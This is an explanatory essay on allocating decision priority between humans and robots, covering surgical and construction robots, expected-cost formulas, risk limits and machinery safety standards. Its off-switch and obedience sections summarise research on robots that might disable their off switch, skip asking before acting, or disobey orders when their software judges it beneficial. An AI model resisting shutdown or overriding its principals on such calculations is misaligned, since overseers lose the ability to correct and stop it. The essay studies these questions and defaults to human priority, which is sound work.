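Since the robot's veto is an exception to the human-first rule, the designer needs evidence that it blocks more slips than useful cuts. Tremor filtering needs little such evidence because, although the robot changes the surgeon's command many times a second, it does so only to produce the movement she meant to make. MicroSure, a robot for repairing blood vessels and nerves, filters out tremor and scales down the surgeon's joystick movements, and she sets the degree of scaling with a foot pedal. Tremor filtering works as long as software can distinguish tremor from intended movement, which is harder with noisier commands such as those from a brain-computer interface.

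Anyone on the surgical team should be able to order an emergency halt, but the surgeon has to decide how to withdraw the instruments afterward. An instrument clamping a bleeding vessel should probably hold on, while one pressing on a nerve should let go, so freezing every joint is not always safe.

Waiting for a person's approval can be dangerous. Ficuciello and colleagues consider a bleeding aneurysm, which a robot might stabilise faster than a surgeon could approve a plan. They suggest that robots might one day have unconditional power over a restricted task of this kind, though no system had it when they wrote. In contrast, Jones and Bramstedt (2026) argue in *The Bot is Up!* that, for now, the surgeon should be able to override or stop the robot at all times. Their argument rests on precaution and two fictional cases, and both writers have paid roles with the drug company Roche. Still,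 their position is the better default until someone shows that a robot handles such a bleed faster and at least as safely.

### What surgical robots can do so far

The answer to the first question, who can make the decision, has begun to change. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported an experiment at Johns Hopkins University in which a robot performed a step of gallbladder removal by itself. One program chooses the next task, or a correction if something has gone wrong, and puts it into words. A second program turns the words into movements. According to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*, the team trained the system on 17 hours of captioned video of researchers removing gallbladders from animal cadavers. The work involves 17 tasks, including identifying ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting.

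The robot succeeded without human intervention on all eight gallbladders, which were outside a living body. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* adds that it recovered from missed instrument placements and coped with blood-like dye that hid the tissue. The article describes eight complete removals, but Kim and colleagues claim autonomy for only one step of the procedure. Eight trials is also a small sample, since a robot with a 30% failure rate would still have about a 6% chance of completing eight independent trials without a failure.

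The robot also accepts spoken commands. The Robot Report gives the examples "grab the gallbladder head" and "move the left arm a bit to the left". The latter can override a manoeuvre, but it takes a second or two to say, so a surgeon would still need a faster way to halt the robot. The planning program also issues corrections in words, so a designer would have to specify that the surgeon's command replaces the program's. Nobody intervened in the eight successes, so they are not evidence of how well speech settles such conflicts.

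Surgical robots in hospitals have much less autonomy than those in laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (2026), a review, puts most commercial systems at level 0. It describes managing the surgeon's view as a natural place to introduce autonomy, because a robot can do routine camera work without replacing the surgeon's judgement. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026), a system managed the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects. The view was better and the reported workload lower than with a human assistant. The four questions also favour the robot here, because a surgeon quickly notices a bad camera angle and can correct it. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots at following a suture, the assistant's job of managing the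 thread while the surgeon sews. This is a somewhat harder case, because a badly pulled thread can tear tissue.

Some designs vary the robot's share of control with its certainty. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (2026) describes STAR as blending the surgeon's control with its own in this way. Jones and Bramstedt want surgical robots to report their uncertainty to the surgeon. Both measures help only when the software registers its uncertainty. If it is confidently wrong, blending by certainty gives the robot the most influence when it should have the least.

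### An order of commands for a construction robot

*A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a full ranking, in three layers, for a two-armed robot that drills holes, places brackets and fastens screws. The human dominates the top layer, which covers goals and risks, and the robot dominates the bottom layer, which covers force and motion. In the middle layer, the human gives rough guidance and the robot refines it.

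When commands conflict, an emergency stop comes first, then limits on force and workspace, then the operator's override, then the robot's own program. With u_h for the operator's command, u_r for the robot's and S for a filter that enforces the limits, the motors receive

- 0 if the emergency stop is active
- S(u_h) if the operator is holding the override button
- S(α·u_h + (1 − α)·u_r) otherwise.

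The override replaces the mixture instead of adding to it, which avoids the compromise speeds that made blending dangerous at the doorway. But the filter applies to the operator too. Chen and colleagues write that she "retains full supervisory authority", but she has full authority only over goals and stopping, not over force. She can take over while the robot is aligning the drill, but while it is drilling she can intervene only with the emergency stop. The stop takes about 120 milliseconds to work, so at the contact speed limit of 8 centimetres a second the tool could travel about another centimetre.

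Chen and colleagues then varied which stages of drilling the operator controlled. Ten novices made ten attempts each at every setting that involved a person, and the robot made 100 attempts on its own.

| Stages under the operator's control | Successful holes | Average tilt of the hole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.8° |
| Choosing the target | 92% | 2.5° |
| Target and rough approach | 88% | 3.0° |
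| Target, approach and fine alignment | 72% | 12.2° |
| All except withdrawing the drill | 58% | 14.5° |
| All | 53% | 15.0° |

Performance dropped little when the operator controlled the first two stages, but the tilt quadrupled when the operator also controlled fine alignment. In the main experiment, operators also controlled three of the five stages, but they withdrew the drill instead of aligning it. They succeeded 82% of the time, with an average tilt of 2.2°. They had more freedom to recover from errors in that experiment, so the results aren't fully comparable, but they do suggest that a designer learns little from knowing what share of the stages a person controls.

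The robot's advantage also depended on how much of the target was visible. When the researchers hid three quarters of it, the robot's success rate when working alone fell from 96% to 33%, while the rate under shared control fell only from 82% to 73%, because operators could reinterpret the scene and correct the aim. With a quarter hidden, the robot alone still did better than shared control. A ranking for target selection should therefore specify the level of visibility it applies to. The tests used a laboratory mock-up and novice operators, and experienced operators might have aligned the drill much better.

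### Decisions that the list leaves out

Ranking commands settles conflicts that the designer has foreseen. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for finding conflicts that the designer missed. It sorts 361 requirements for human-robot teams, collected from 14 standards, reports and papers, into 21 kinds, and classes each kind as human-led, robot-led, shared or some combination of these.

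In their account, handling a failure involves several steps. The robot usually leads in detecting the failure, a human usually chooses the response, and the two share its execution. A designer who lists only "handle failures" will miss the point where the decision passes from the robot to the human. Mavridou and colleagues cite research indicating that confusion over who is in charge of shared tasks contributes to safety incidents.

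But the label "shared" is still ambiguous. Mavridou and colleagues match it to levels 5 and 6 of the ten-step automation scale, which cover both approval and veto, so when the operator is distracted, one "shared" function can wait while another acts. For such functions, the designer still needs an order like the one Chen and colleagues provide.

Mavridou and colleagues also checked their categories against 448 further requirements from 19 sources. Only four concerned overriding or shutting down the robot, three concerned starting or restarting it, and one concerned recovery from failure. This suggests that people who write requirements tend to neglect what happens when normal operation ends. It doesn't prove that real robots lack these functions, because the sample leaned towards English-language sources and one research conference. One exception in their first collection, from an international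 standard, lets autonomous operation resume after a failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace.

### The finished ranking and its faults

For the surgical robot, checking for neglected decisions adds at least two rows, one for what happens after a halt and one for unexpected findings.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Who ranks first | Powers |
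|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which operation | Usually days | Rarely | Patient and surgeon jointly | Either can refuse; the robot has none |
| Cutting plan | Minutes to days | Until cutting starts | Surgeon | The robot may propose a plan but needs her approval |
| Changing the plan during surgery | Seconds | Partly | Surgeon | Veto over small adjustments, approval of large ones |
| Stopping the tool at a boundary | A fraction of a second | Not if it cuts a vessel | Robot | Veto over the surgeon's movement |
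| Moving the boundary | Seconds or more | Until the tool crosses it | Surgeon | Override through a deliberate act |
| Tremor filtering | Milliseconds | Yes | Surgeon on settings | The robot corrects each movement within them |
| Emergency halt | Under a second | Usually | Whoever orders the stop | Veto for the whole team and the robot |
| Withdrawing or restarting after a halt | Seconds to minutes | Partly | Surgeon | The robot needs her approval |
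| Unexpected finding | Minutes | Not if someone removes tissue | Surgeon, within the patient's consent | The robot reports it and waits |

Without the last row, no one would be assigned to make the decision. In one of Jones and Bramstedt's fictional cases, a level 4 robot misses a treatable tumour beside the organ it is operating on. The surgeon is not involved at that point, and the patient learns of the tumour six months later. Jones and Bramstedt also imagine that the robot recognises the tumour but has no rule for whether to remove it, report it or ignore it. They think it should tell the surgeon. She needs to know what the patient would want, and she can only ask before the anaesthetic.

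Another fault is a veto that nobody has time to use. If a tool moves at 10 millimetres a second and an artery is 3 millimetres away, the surgeon has 0.3 seconds to notice the danger and stop the tool. Writing "surgeon: veto" in that row would blame her for harm she had no time to prevent. The designer could slow the tool near vessels, make the robot pause for approval, or rely on a boundary and name the engineer who answers for it. Jones and Bramstedt would leave ultimate accountability with the surgeon in every case. Ficuciello and colleagues more plausibly divide the duties among surgeons, hospitals, engineers and manufacturers by competence and role.

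A row can also list someone who has the time but not the skill. One reason to automate the stitching of tiny blood vessels is to let less experienced surgeons offer operations that few surgeons can now perform. But Ficuciello and colleagues note that perhaps only an expert microsurgeon can tell when the robot is stitching badly. They ask whether training could teach less experienced surgeons to supervise stitching they could not do themselves. If it can't, a hospital that insists on competent supervision will still need its experts to supervise the robot, and will treat fewer additional patients than expected.

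## Comparing the expected costs of human and robot priority

A hospital that has its experts watch a surgical robot pays for their time, which is worthwhile only if they prevent enough harm. For each decision, a designer can estimate the expected cost, including harm, of giving priority to the human or to the robot, and choose the ranking with the lower expected cost.

Take the robot that drills into the outside wall of an office block, and suppose that the operator can veto each hole before drilling starts. The robot picks a bad spot, such as one with a water pipe behind it, with probability e, and each bad hole causes an average loss of L. If the robot has priority, nobody stops it, and the expected cost per hole is

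eL

If the operator has priority, she vetoes a bad choice with probability d and misses the rest. She also vetoes a good choice by mistake with probability f, and each mistaken veto costs M in delay. Her attention costs c per hole whether or not anything goes wrong. The expected cost per hole is then

e(1 − d)L + (1 − e)fM + c

Suppose that e = 0.01, d = 0.6, f = 0.02, L = €10,000, M = €200 and c = €10. These figures, like all the others for this robot, are invented. Robot priority costs €100 per hole. Human priority costs €40 for the bad holes that the operator misses, about €4 for her mistaken vetoes and €10 for her attention. The total is about €54 per hole, or €46 less than robot priority.

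About 77% of her vetoes are still mistaken. Over 10,000 holes, the robot picks 100 bad spots, and she blocks 60 of them along with 198 of the 9,900 good ones. Her vetoes save money overall, because the 60 correct ones save €600,000, while the 198 mistaken ones cost about €40,000 and her attention costs €100,000. A manager who read only the log might miss this. In the invented case of 1,000 decisions, where the operator was wrong in most disagreements with the robot, every mistake counted equally. Here a burst pipe costs fifty times as much as a needless delay, so giving her priority can save money even if she is wrong in most conflicts.

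### Better robots and costlier stops

If the manufacturer improves the robot until e is 0.001, the order reverses. Robot priority now costs €10 per hole and human priority about €18, although the operator is as good as before. The two rankings cost the same when

e = (c + fM) / (dL + fM)

which is about 0.0023 with these figures, or one bad hole in roughly 430. Below that rate, the operator's attention and mistaken vetoes together cost more than she saves by catching errors.

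Her attention makes up €10 of the €18, so the contractor might have her watch four robots at once. If she stayed equally alert, human priority would cost about €10.50 per hole, almost as little as robot priority. She would probably be less alert, though, and the lower d would reduce the saving.

Another way to save attention is to have her review only some of the holes. How many she must review depends on more than the robot's error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI programs that carry out long tasks on computers, cites a measurement of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. A plausible explanation is that errors are easier to pick out in some systems than in others. A buyer who compares two robots by accuracy alone could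 therefore badly misjudge the cost of supervising them.

The cost of a mistaken veto, M, matters as much as the robot's error rate, e. Suppose e is again 0.01, but the robot is also holding a heavy panel above the pavement, so stopping it means closing the street. If M rises to €5,000, human priority costs about €149 per hole, while robot priority still costs €100. With these figures, the veto is worth having only if the engineers can provide a safe stop that brings M below about €2,500.

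When stopping is expensive, an override may be better than a veto. Suppose the operator moves the drill to a spot she chooses without stopping the work, and 5% of her choices are bad. Human priority then costs about €63 whatever M is, compared with €54 for a veto when stops are cheap and €149 when they are expensive. The override costs less than robot priority as long as fewer than about 19% of her choices are bad.

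| Conditions | Robot priority | Human priority |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, e = 0.01, M = €200 | €100 | €54 |
| Veto, e = 0.001, M = €200 | €10 | €18 |
| Veto, e = 0.01, M = €5,000 | €100 | €149 |
| Override, e = 0.01, 5% of her own choices bad | €100 | €63 |

### The off-switch game

In these examples the designer compares the costs once and builds the result into the machine. A robot's software could also compare the costs before each action, but it might then calculate that it should not let anyone interfere. A robot built to pursue a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch working.

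In their model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The outcome is worth U to the human if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not. The robot's software aims at the best result for the human, but only the human knows U. The software has a probability distribution over the possible values.

A rational human allows the action whenever U is not negative, so waiting is worth U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. Without asking, the robot can get only the better of two averages, the one from always acting and the one from switching off. The gain from deferring to the human is therefore

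E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's probability distribution. The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0 in every case. It is positive whenever the robot's software gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, however confident it is of one or the other.

Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −12 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 7.8 on average, and deferring to a human who is always right is worth 9, a gain of 1.2. If the human instead answers wrongly with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 9 − 10.2ε, which exceeds 7.8 only if ε is below about 12%. This is the same calculation as in the drilling example, with e = 0.1, L = 12, M = 10 and nothing subtracted for the human's attention.

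Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model of human error, in which a mistake becomes less likely as more depends on the decision. If the robot's distribution over U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if something unrelated to U, such as lightning, tripped the switch equally often. The first term offsets this loss, and is large when the robot is very uncertain about U and the human's decisions follow U closely.

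A robot has little reason to defer when its task is clear and its supervisor is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The toddler could not recognise a fault in the driving or respond to it properly, so it would be irresponsible to offer them an off switch.

The model's assumption that people err least when the stakes are highest may be wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island made their worst mistake during the emergency. If pressure makes people less reliable, a robot that relied on the model would defer to them too readily in a crisis.

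Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot becomes less useful if a designer, trying to guarantee deference, makes it more uncertain about what people want than the evidence warrants. They also found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot must have some uncertainty if it is to leave its off switch alone when the human is imperfectly rational.

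### Misleading answers and the price of asking

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small amount of human error can remove the reason to defer. A personal assistant program is considering an expensive hotel for its user, and gives equal probability to every value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the user's answers are misleading, the program does better by booking without asking. The limit was 12% in the earlier example because asking gained more there. The limit falls as the program becomes more confident.

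That is reasonable if the confidence is justified. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers find it hard to specify what people want, and Neth points out that specifying the right initial probabilities is presumably just as hard. A program with badly wrong probabilities may be confident in the cases where people most need to stop it. He also uses Stuart Russell's example of a machine considering a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange. The machine might calculate that it should go ahead without asking, and that calculation could be wrong.

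Neth also distinguishes listening from deferring. Extra information never makes a perfectly rational agent worse off on average, provided the agent can still choose what to do afterwards, but deferring removes that choice. A robot could have good reason to ask for the operator's opinion and then ignore it, which would not give her priority.

The original game also assigns no cost to asking. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks whether it should switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. In the example with +10 and −12, if the human errs 5% of the time, asking is worth 0.69, so a robot that counts the human's time would stop asking once a question cost more than that. Later models include this cost. *The Oversight Game* (2025) applies it to each question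 whether or not the human then intervenes, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) has one cost for asking and another for overseeing. A designer could divide c in the same way, since an operator who glances at a request and approves it spends less time than one who investigates.

Freedman and Gleave also drop the assumption that the robot acts only once. Suppose it has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other may be good, so it has a reason to stay on and propose that one. They restore deference by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. The human can then use the off switch only when she wants the robot to stop altogether. In shared control, a stop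 button that can mean either "not that" or "stop working altogether" leaves the robot to guess which one the human meant.

### When each side knows something different

At the damaged building's doorway, the operator has a camera image and the robot has a range reading, so neither has all the evidence. The off-switch game doesn't cover this situation because its human is assumed to know everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the game without that assumption.

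In one of their examples, a program helps a user to delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the program knows whether the code it has obtained is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
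|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always asks before running the code, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. It is better for the program to run the old code without asking and ask only about the new code, which is worth 1.75. The old code can do little damage, and asking about it would lead the user of version 1.0 to refuse code that works.

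Although neither side makes a mistake here and both want the same outcome, always letting the human decide would be worse than dividing the decisions. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely decide alone, even if it doesn't know everything relevant. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information may, surprisingly, make it optimal for the machine to defer less often.

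Garber and colleagues also find that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can decide alone. In the example, the program could tell the user which version the code is for, and she could decide correctly every time. A better display may therefore help more than a new ranking. But they assume rational people and free communication, and an operator who is steering a robot through rubble has little attention to spare for its sensor readings.

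### Should a robot ever disobey?

Operators can give bad orders as well as bad answers to a robot's proposals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a human who repeatedly orders a robot to take an action. An action's value depends on features such as its speed or noise, each weighted by how much the human cares about it. The human knows these weights, but the robot's software has to estimate them from her orders. It may take a different action if it calculates that she would prefer the result.

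The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the human ordered. Obeying every order gives an advantage of zero, so a robot can improve on its orders only by sometimes disobeying. With a correct model of the human, the best robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it ends up obeying only the orders that are best for the human. Someone who often errs eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot learns more slowly because that person's orders are less informative.

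The result changes if the robot's model of the human is wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot's software has weights for speed and battery use but not for noise, and a worker keeps ordering it to take the long way round an office to limit noise there. The robot would treat her orders as mistakes and drive past the office anyway. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient, and still did better than robots that always obeyed.

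Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a test. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. For each order, its software checks whether the robot would have obeyed if that order had been its first. Under the estimation method they recommend, a robot with the right features should almost always agree with a first order. If the robot often disagrees, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now designers should "err on the side of obedience".

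This supports giving humans priority as the default and provides a way to test whether a robot should have priority instead. The evidence comes from simulated humans whose errors follow a convenient pattern and whose wishes never change, so a robot that passed the test would still need a trial with real users.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a similar difficulty for the off-switch game. The first version of an advanced system may well contain errors, and people need to be able to correct the system despite them. If the robot defers only because of what its software calculates, a software error can stop it from deferring.

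One response is to keep deference out of the calculation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving a system five separate goals in a strict order: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact on the surroundings, and the task. No gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. This protects people much better against a robot whose software makes errors with high confidence. It also requires the robot to accept a mistaken stop however much harm the stop causes, so it suits the drilling robot on an ordinary day better than the robot with a panel above the street, and it doesn't suit the toddler's car at all.

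### Prices in a real workplace

Robotics researchers have also used costs to divide up work as it happens. In an early example, *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation based on Human Ergonomics Risk Prediction* (Merlo, Lamon and colleagues, 2021), a worker and a robot arm assembled a corner joint and three aluminium bars. Before each of the five steps, software compared the costs of assigning it to the worker and to the robot, and a monitor displayed the result.

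The software used data from the worker's motion-capture suit to estimate wear on the shoulder, elbow, wrist, trunk and neck on a scale from 0 to 1. Wear rose with time spent in awkward postures and fell during rest. The software then predicted the wear on each joint after the next step. Each joint added 1 to the worker's cost if its predicted wear was at most 0.25, 10 if it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and 100 if it was 0.75 or more. The robot's cost was always 35.

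For the first step, three of the worker's joints were in the middle range and two were low, so the penalty for using the worker was 32, and the software assigned the step to the worker. In the second step, a fourth joint would have entered the middle range and raised the penalty to at least 41, so the robot took over and the worker rested. The worker did the third and fourth steps, and the robot did the fifth. When the software did not account for accumulated wear, it assigned all five steps to the worker.

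Merlo and colleagues set the robot's cost at 35 so that the robot would take over if one joint reached the high range or at least four were in the middle range. The number does not represent electricity, time or mistakes. They note that lowering it favours the robot and raising it favours the human. At 30, the robot would have done the first step as well. A ranking can be hidden in a number that looks like a cost, so anyone judging such a system should ask who chose the number and why.

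Merlo and colleagues' software allocated steps between the worker and the robot. It didn't settle conflicts between commands, but the worker had to follow the instructions on the monitor, so the software had priority in deciding who did each step. Merlo and colleagues describe an earlier design by Darvish and colleagues in which the worker could carry out a suggested step or hand it to the robot. That design would have let a worker with a sore shoulder decide whether to do the step. The experiment was a proof of concept with one worker, and Merlo and colleagues call for tests on others.

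In *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025) review methods that reduce physical strain, balance mental load and preferences, or combine several criteria. They want the system to decide who leads at each moment based on how informative and reliable the human's and the robot's inputs are. Combining criteria makes the weights harder to choose, because someone has to decide how much mental effort is acceptable for a given reduction in physical strain.

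The recent work most similar to the drilling formula concerns AI agents, such as programs that write code, rather than robots. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits of a project against the costs of operation, supervision, risk and each handover between human and machine. Its main addition is to let e change over time. For example, an agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result makes its next mistake more likely. Yan, Roze and colleagues examined 950 recorded runs of AI agents, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions, and a second set of coding sessions. In both, a model that included earlier incidents predicted later ones better than a model that did not.

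For the drilling robot, this would make a single fixed ranking wasteful. If e is normally 0.001 but rises to 0.01 after a mistake, the robot should normally have priority, and the operator should regain her veto after a badly drilled hole until the risk subsides. The cost of a handover limits how often switching is worthwhile. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, a policy that switched in this way did better overall than permanent human direction or permanent autonomy. Permanent human direction gave the best final quality but had the highest operating cost.

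The simulations assume that supervision makes incidents less likely to spread and that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. But some incidents, such as a burst pipe behind a wall, may go unnoticed for days. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such delays let incidents accumulate and may make steady supervision more valuable than waiting for a warning.

### What the comparison leaves out

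The total cost doesn't show who bears it. When e fell to 0.001, moving from human to robot priority reduced the cost per hole from about €18 to €10. The contractor saves €14 in attention and delays, but the expected loss from bad holes rises from €4 to €10. If tenants or passers-by bear that loss, the contractor saves money at their expense. Because the total is lower, the contractor could compensate them and still save money, but it may not do so.

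If the operator's employer judges her by the number of holes per shift, each veto counts against her, and she will probably veto less often than the designer assumed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people whose employers measure throughput should be able to override a system without harming their careers. Without such a rule, d depends partly on the pay scheme, and a designer who measured it in a laboratory would overestimate it.

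A calculation for a single hole also ignores how the operator's skill changes over the years. Suppose that the contractor gives the robot priority and the operator stops practising, until she would catch only 10% of bad choices instead of 60%. Then a faulty software update raises e to 0.01. With her veto restored, each hole would cost about €104, compared with €100 if the robot stayed in charge and €54 if a practised operator had the veto. The contractor has lost its fallback, and the calculation for each hole never included that loss. The contractor could prevent this by having her choose some of the spots herself, and count the extra expense as a cost of robot priority.

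Dignity is harder to include. A designer could add a cost for each time a wheelchair overrules its user, but the ranking would then depend on a figure the designer picked, like the robot's price of 35. Adding a cost also implies that a large enough saving would justify taking the decision away from her. It is better to rule out any arrangement she hasn't agreed to, and then compare the costs of the rest.

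Even the costs that belong in the formula may be guesses. To be 95% confident that e is below the break-even point of 0.0023, the contractor would need nearly 1,300 independent holes with no bad ones. Measuring d takes even longer, because the operator can only catch errors that occur. At e = 0.001, it would take about 50,000 holes to produce 50 errors for her to catch or miss. Testers can insert errors, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases known to be wrong. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than the robot's real ones, and people may pay more attention when they expect a test.

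The loss L is also an average, and a few deaths can barely change an average over thousands of cheap repairs, which is one reason to add a risk limit. For ordinary losses, the designer can use ranges instead of single figures. If tests put e between 0.005 and 0.02, the drilling operator's veto has the lower expected cost at both ends, so the exact value doesn't matter. If they put e between 0.001 and 0.005, either ranking could have the lower expected cost. In that case, the people who want robot priority haven't met their burden of proof, and the operator keeps her veto.

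## Setting limits on severe and uncertain harm

Two methods of drilling can have the same expected cost and very different worst outcomes. Suppose one method chips plaster, and repairs average €10 per hole. The other does no damage, except that once in a million holes it brings down part of a wall, which costs €10 million. Both cost €10 per hole on average. But a contractor that drills 10,000 holes with the second method has a 99% chance of paying nothing, so its records will probably show no repair costs for the more dangerous method.

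An average also allows savings elsewhere to offset a death. A risk limit caps the probability of a specified harm, and the cap applies however large those savings are.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The case for a limit is strongest for people like the passers-by below the office block. The operator knows about the robot, is trained and is paid to work near it. A passer-by has none of these advantages and gains nothing from cheaper drilling. The contractor could compensate a tenant for a burst pipe, but not a dead pedestrian. British safety regulators have long drawn a similar distinction, treating a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should face and 1 in 10,000 as the most anyone should impose on the public.

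Nagenborg and colleagues discuss a stricter principle from German constitutional law. In 2006 the constitutional court struck down a provision that would have let the state shoot down an aircraft used as a weapon. The court held that this would violate the dignity of innocent people on board by using their deaths as a means of saving others. Nagenborg and colleagues infer that no law may provide in principle for a few people to become victims for the sake of many.

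That principle doesn't apply directly to the drilling robot. The contractor isn't using anyone's death as a means, and a ban on every risk of death would rule out driving as well as drilling. But the ruling still supports the view that gains to some people can't simply cancel the loss of another person's life. A ceiling is a compromise that permits a small risk but doesn't let the permitted risk grow with the savings.

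### A limit that reverses the cost comparison

When the robot's error rate e was 0.001, robot priority cost €10 per hole and human priority about €18. The operator blocked 60% of the robot's bad choices (d = 0.6) and 2% of its good ones (f = 0.02). The costs covered only property damage, delay and the operator's attention. Suppose that one bad hole in 100 also loosens masonry that kills someone on the pavement. This figure is invented, like the others.

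In every million holes, the robot picks 1,000 bad spots. Under robot priority, it drills all of them and 10 people die. Under human priority, the operator blocks 600, the robot drills the other 400, and 4 people die. A limit of 5 deaths per million holes would rule out robot priority, even though it costs €8 less per hole.

Adding the deaths to the cost comparison would not be enough to correct it, because passers-by would then get less protection in places where operators are better paid. If the operator's attention costs €10 per hole, human priority becomes the cheaper ranking when each death counts for more than about €1.3 million. If it costs €50, each death has to count for more than €8 million, whereas the limit gives the same answer at both wages.

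A limit also needs a sensible unit. A robot that drills 50,000 holes a year could stay within this per-hole limit and still kill someone every four years, which almost nobody would accept on a building site. A per-hole limit also does little to protect someone who works all day in a kiosk under the wall. The designer should add a limit on the yearly risk to the most exposed person.

### From hazards to remaining risk

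Machine designers have a standard procedure for estimating and reducing such risks. It is in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the standard numbered ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization. The designer

1. determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse
2. identifies the hazards
3. estimates the risk from each
4. decides which risks need reducing
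5. eliminates the hazard or reduces the risk, then repeats the assessment if necessary.

For the drilling robot, foreseeable misuse includes running it after someone has taken down the fence around the pavement. The hazards include falling masonry, the moving arm, dust and noise. A burst pipe doesn't count as a hazard, because ISO 12100 covers only harm to people. Under the standard, designers assume that any hazard will eventually hurt someone if nobody addresses it.

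Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is, and whether people can avoid the harm once it begins. A trained worker can often step away from a slow robot arm, but a pedestrian facing away from the wall can't avoid a falling brick.

To reduce a risk, the designer starts with the machine itself, for instance by choosing a drill that shakes the wall less, then adds guards and sensors, and then an emergency stop and warnings. A person's vigilance comes late in this order, so a designer should try to make the operator's veto less necessary before relying on it. The standard also ranks design considerations, with safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost. Cost still matters because the aim is the greatest *practicable* reduction in risk. The designer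 then has to judge whether the remaining risk, called the residual risk, is low enough.

### What a risk matrix can hide

Many designers estimate risk with a matrix. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which reprints an ISO guide from 2012, gives this example:

| Probability of harm | Catastrophic | Serious | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | High | High | High | Medium |
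| Likely | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Unlikely | Medium | Medium | Low | Negligible |
| Remote | Low | Low | Negligible | Negligible |

"Catastrophic" covers death and permanent disability, and "remote" means a probability close to zero. A remote chance of death therefore gets the same rating as a likely scratch. For a single hole, the chance of a death is 10 in a million under robot priority and 4 in a million under human priority. Both chances are remote and rate as low, so the matrix can't distinguish between two rankings that fall on opposite sides of the limit.

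The rating also depends on the unit of time or activity used to measure the probability. The guide recommends using some such interval but doesn't specify which. Twenty robots that each drill 50,000 holes a year would drill a million in total. Under robot priority, at least one death in that year is almost certain, so the rating rises from low to high even though the robots are the same.

Scoring systems have a similar weakness. In one that the guide describes, exposure at least once an hour gets 5 points, and exposure less than once a year gets 2. The assessor adds these points to those for the probability of the dangerous event and the difficulty of avoiding it. A fence that cut exposure from once an hour to less than once a year would reduce it by a factor of more than 8,000, but would lower the total by only 3 points.

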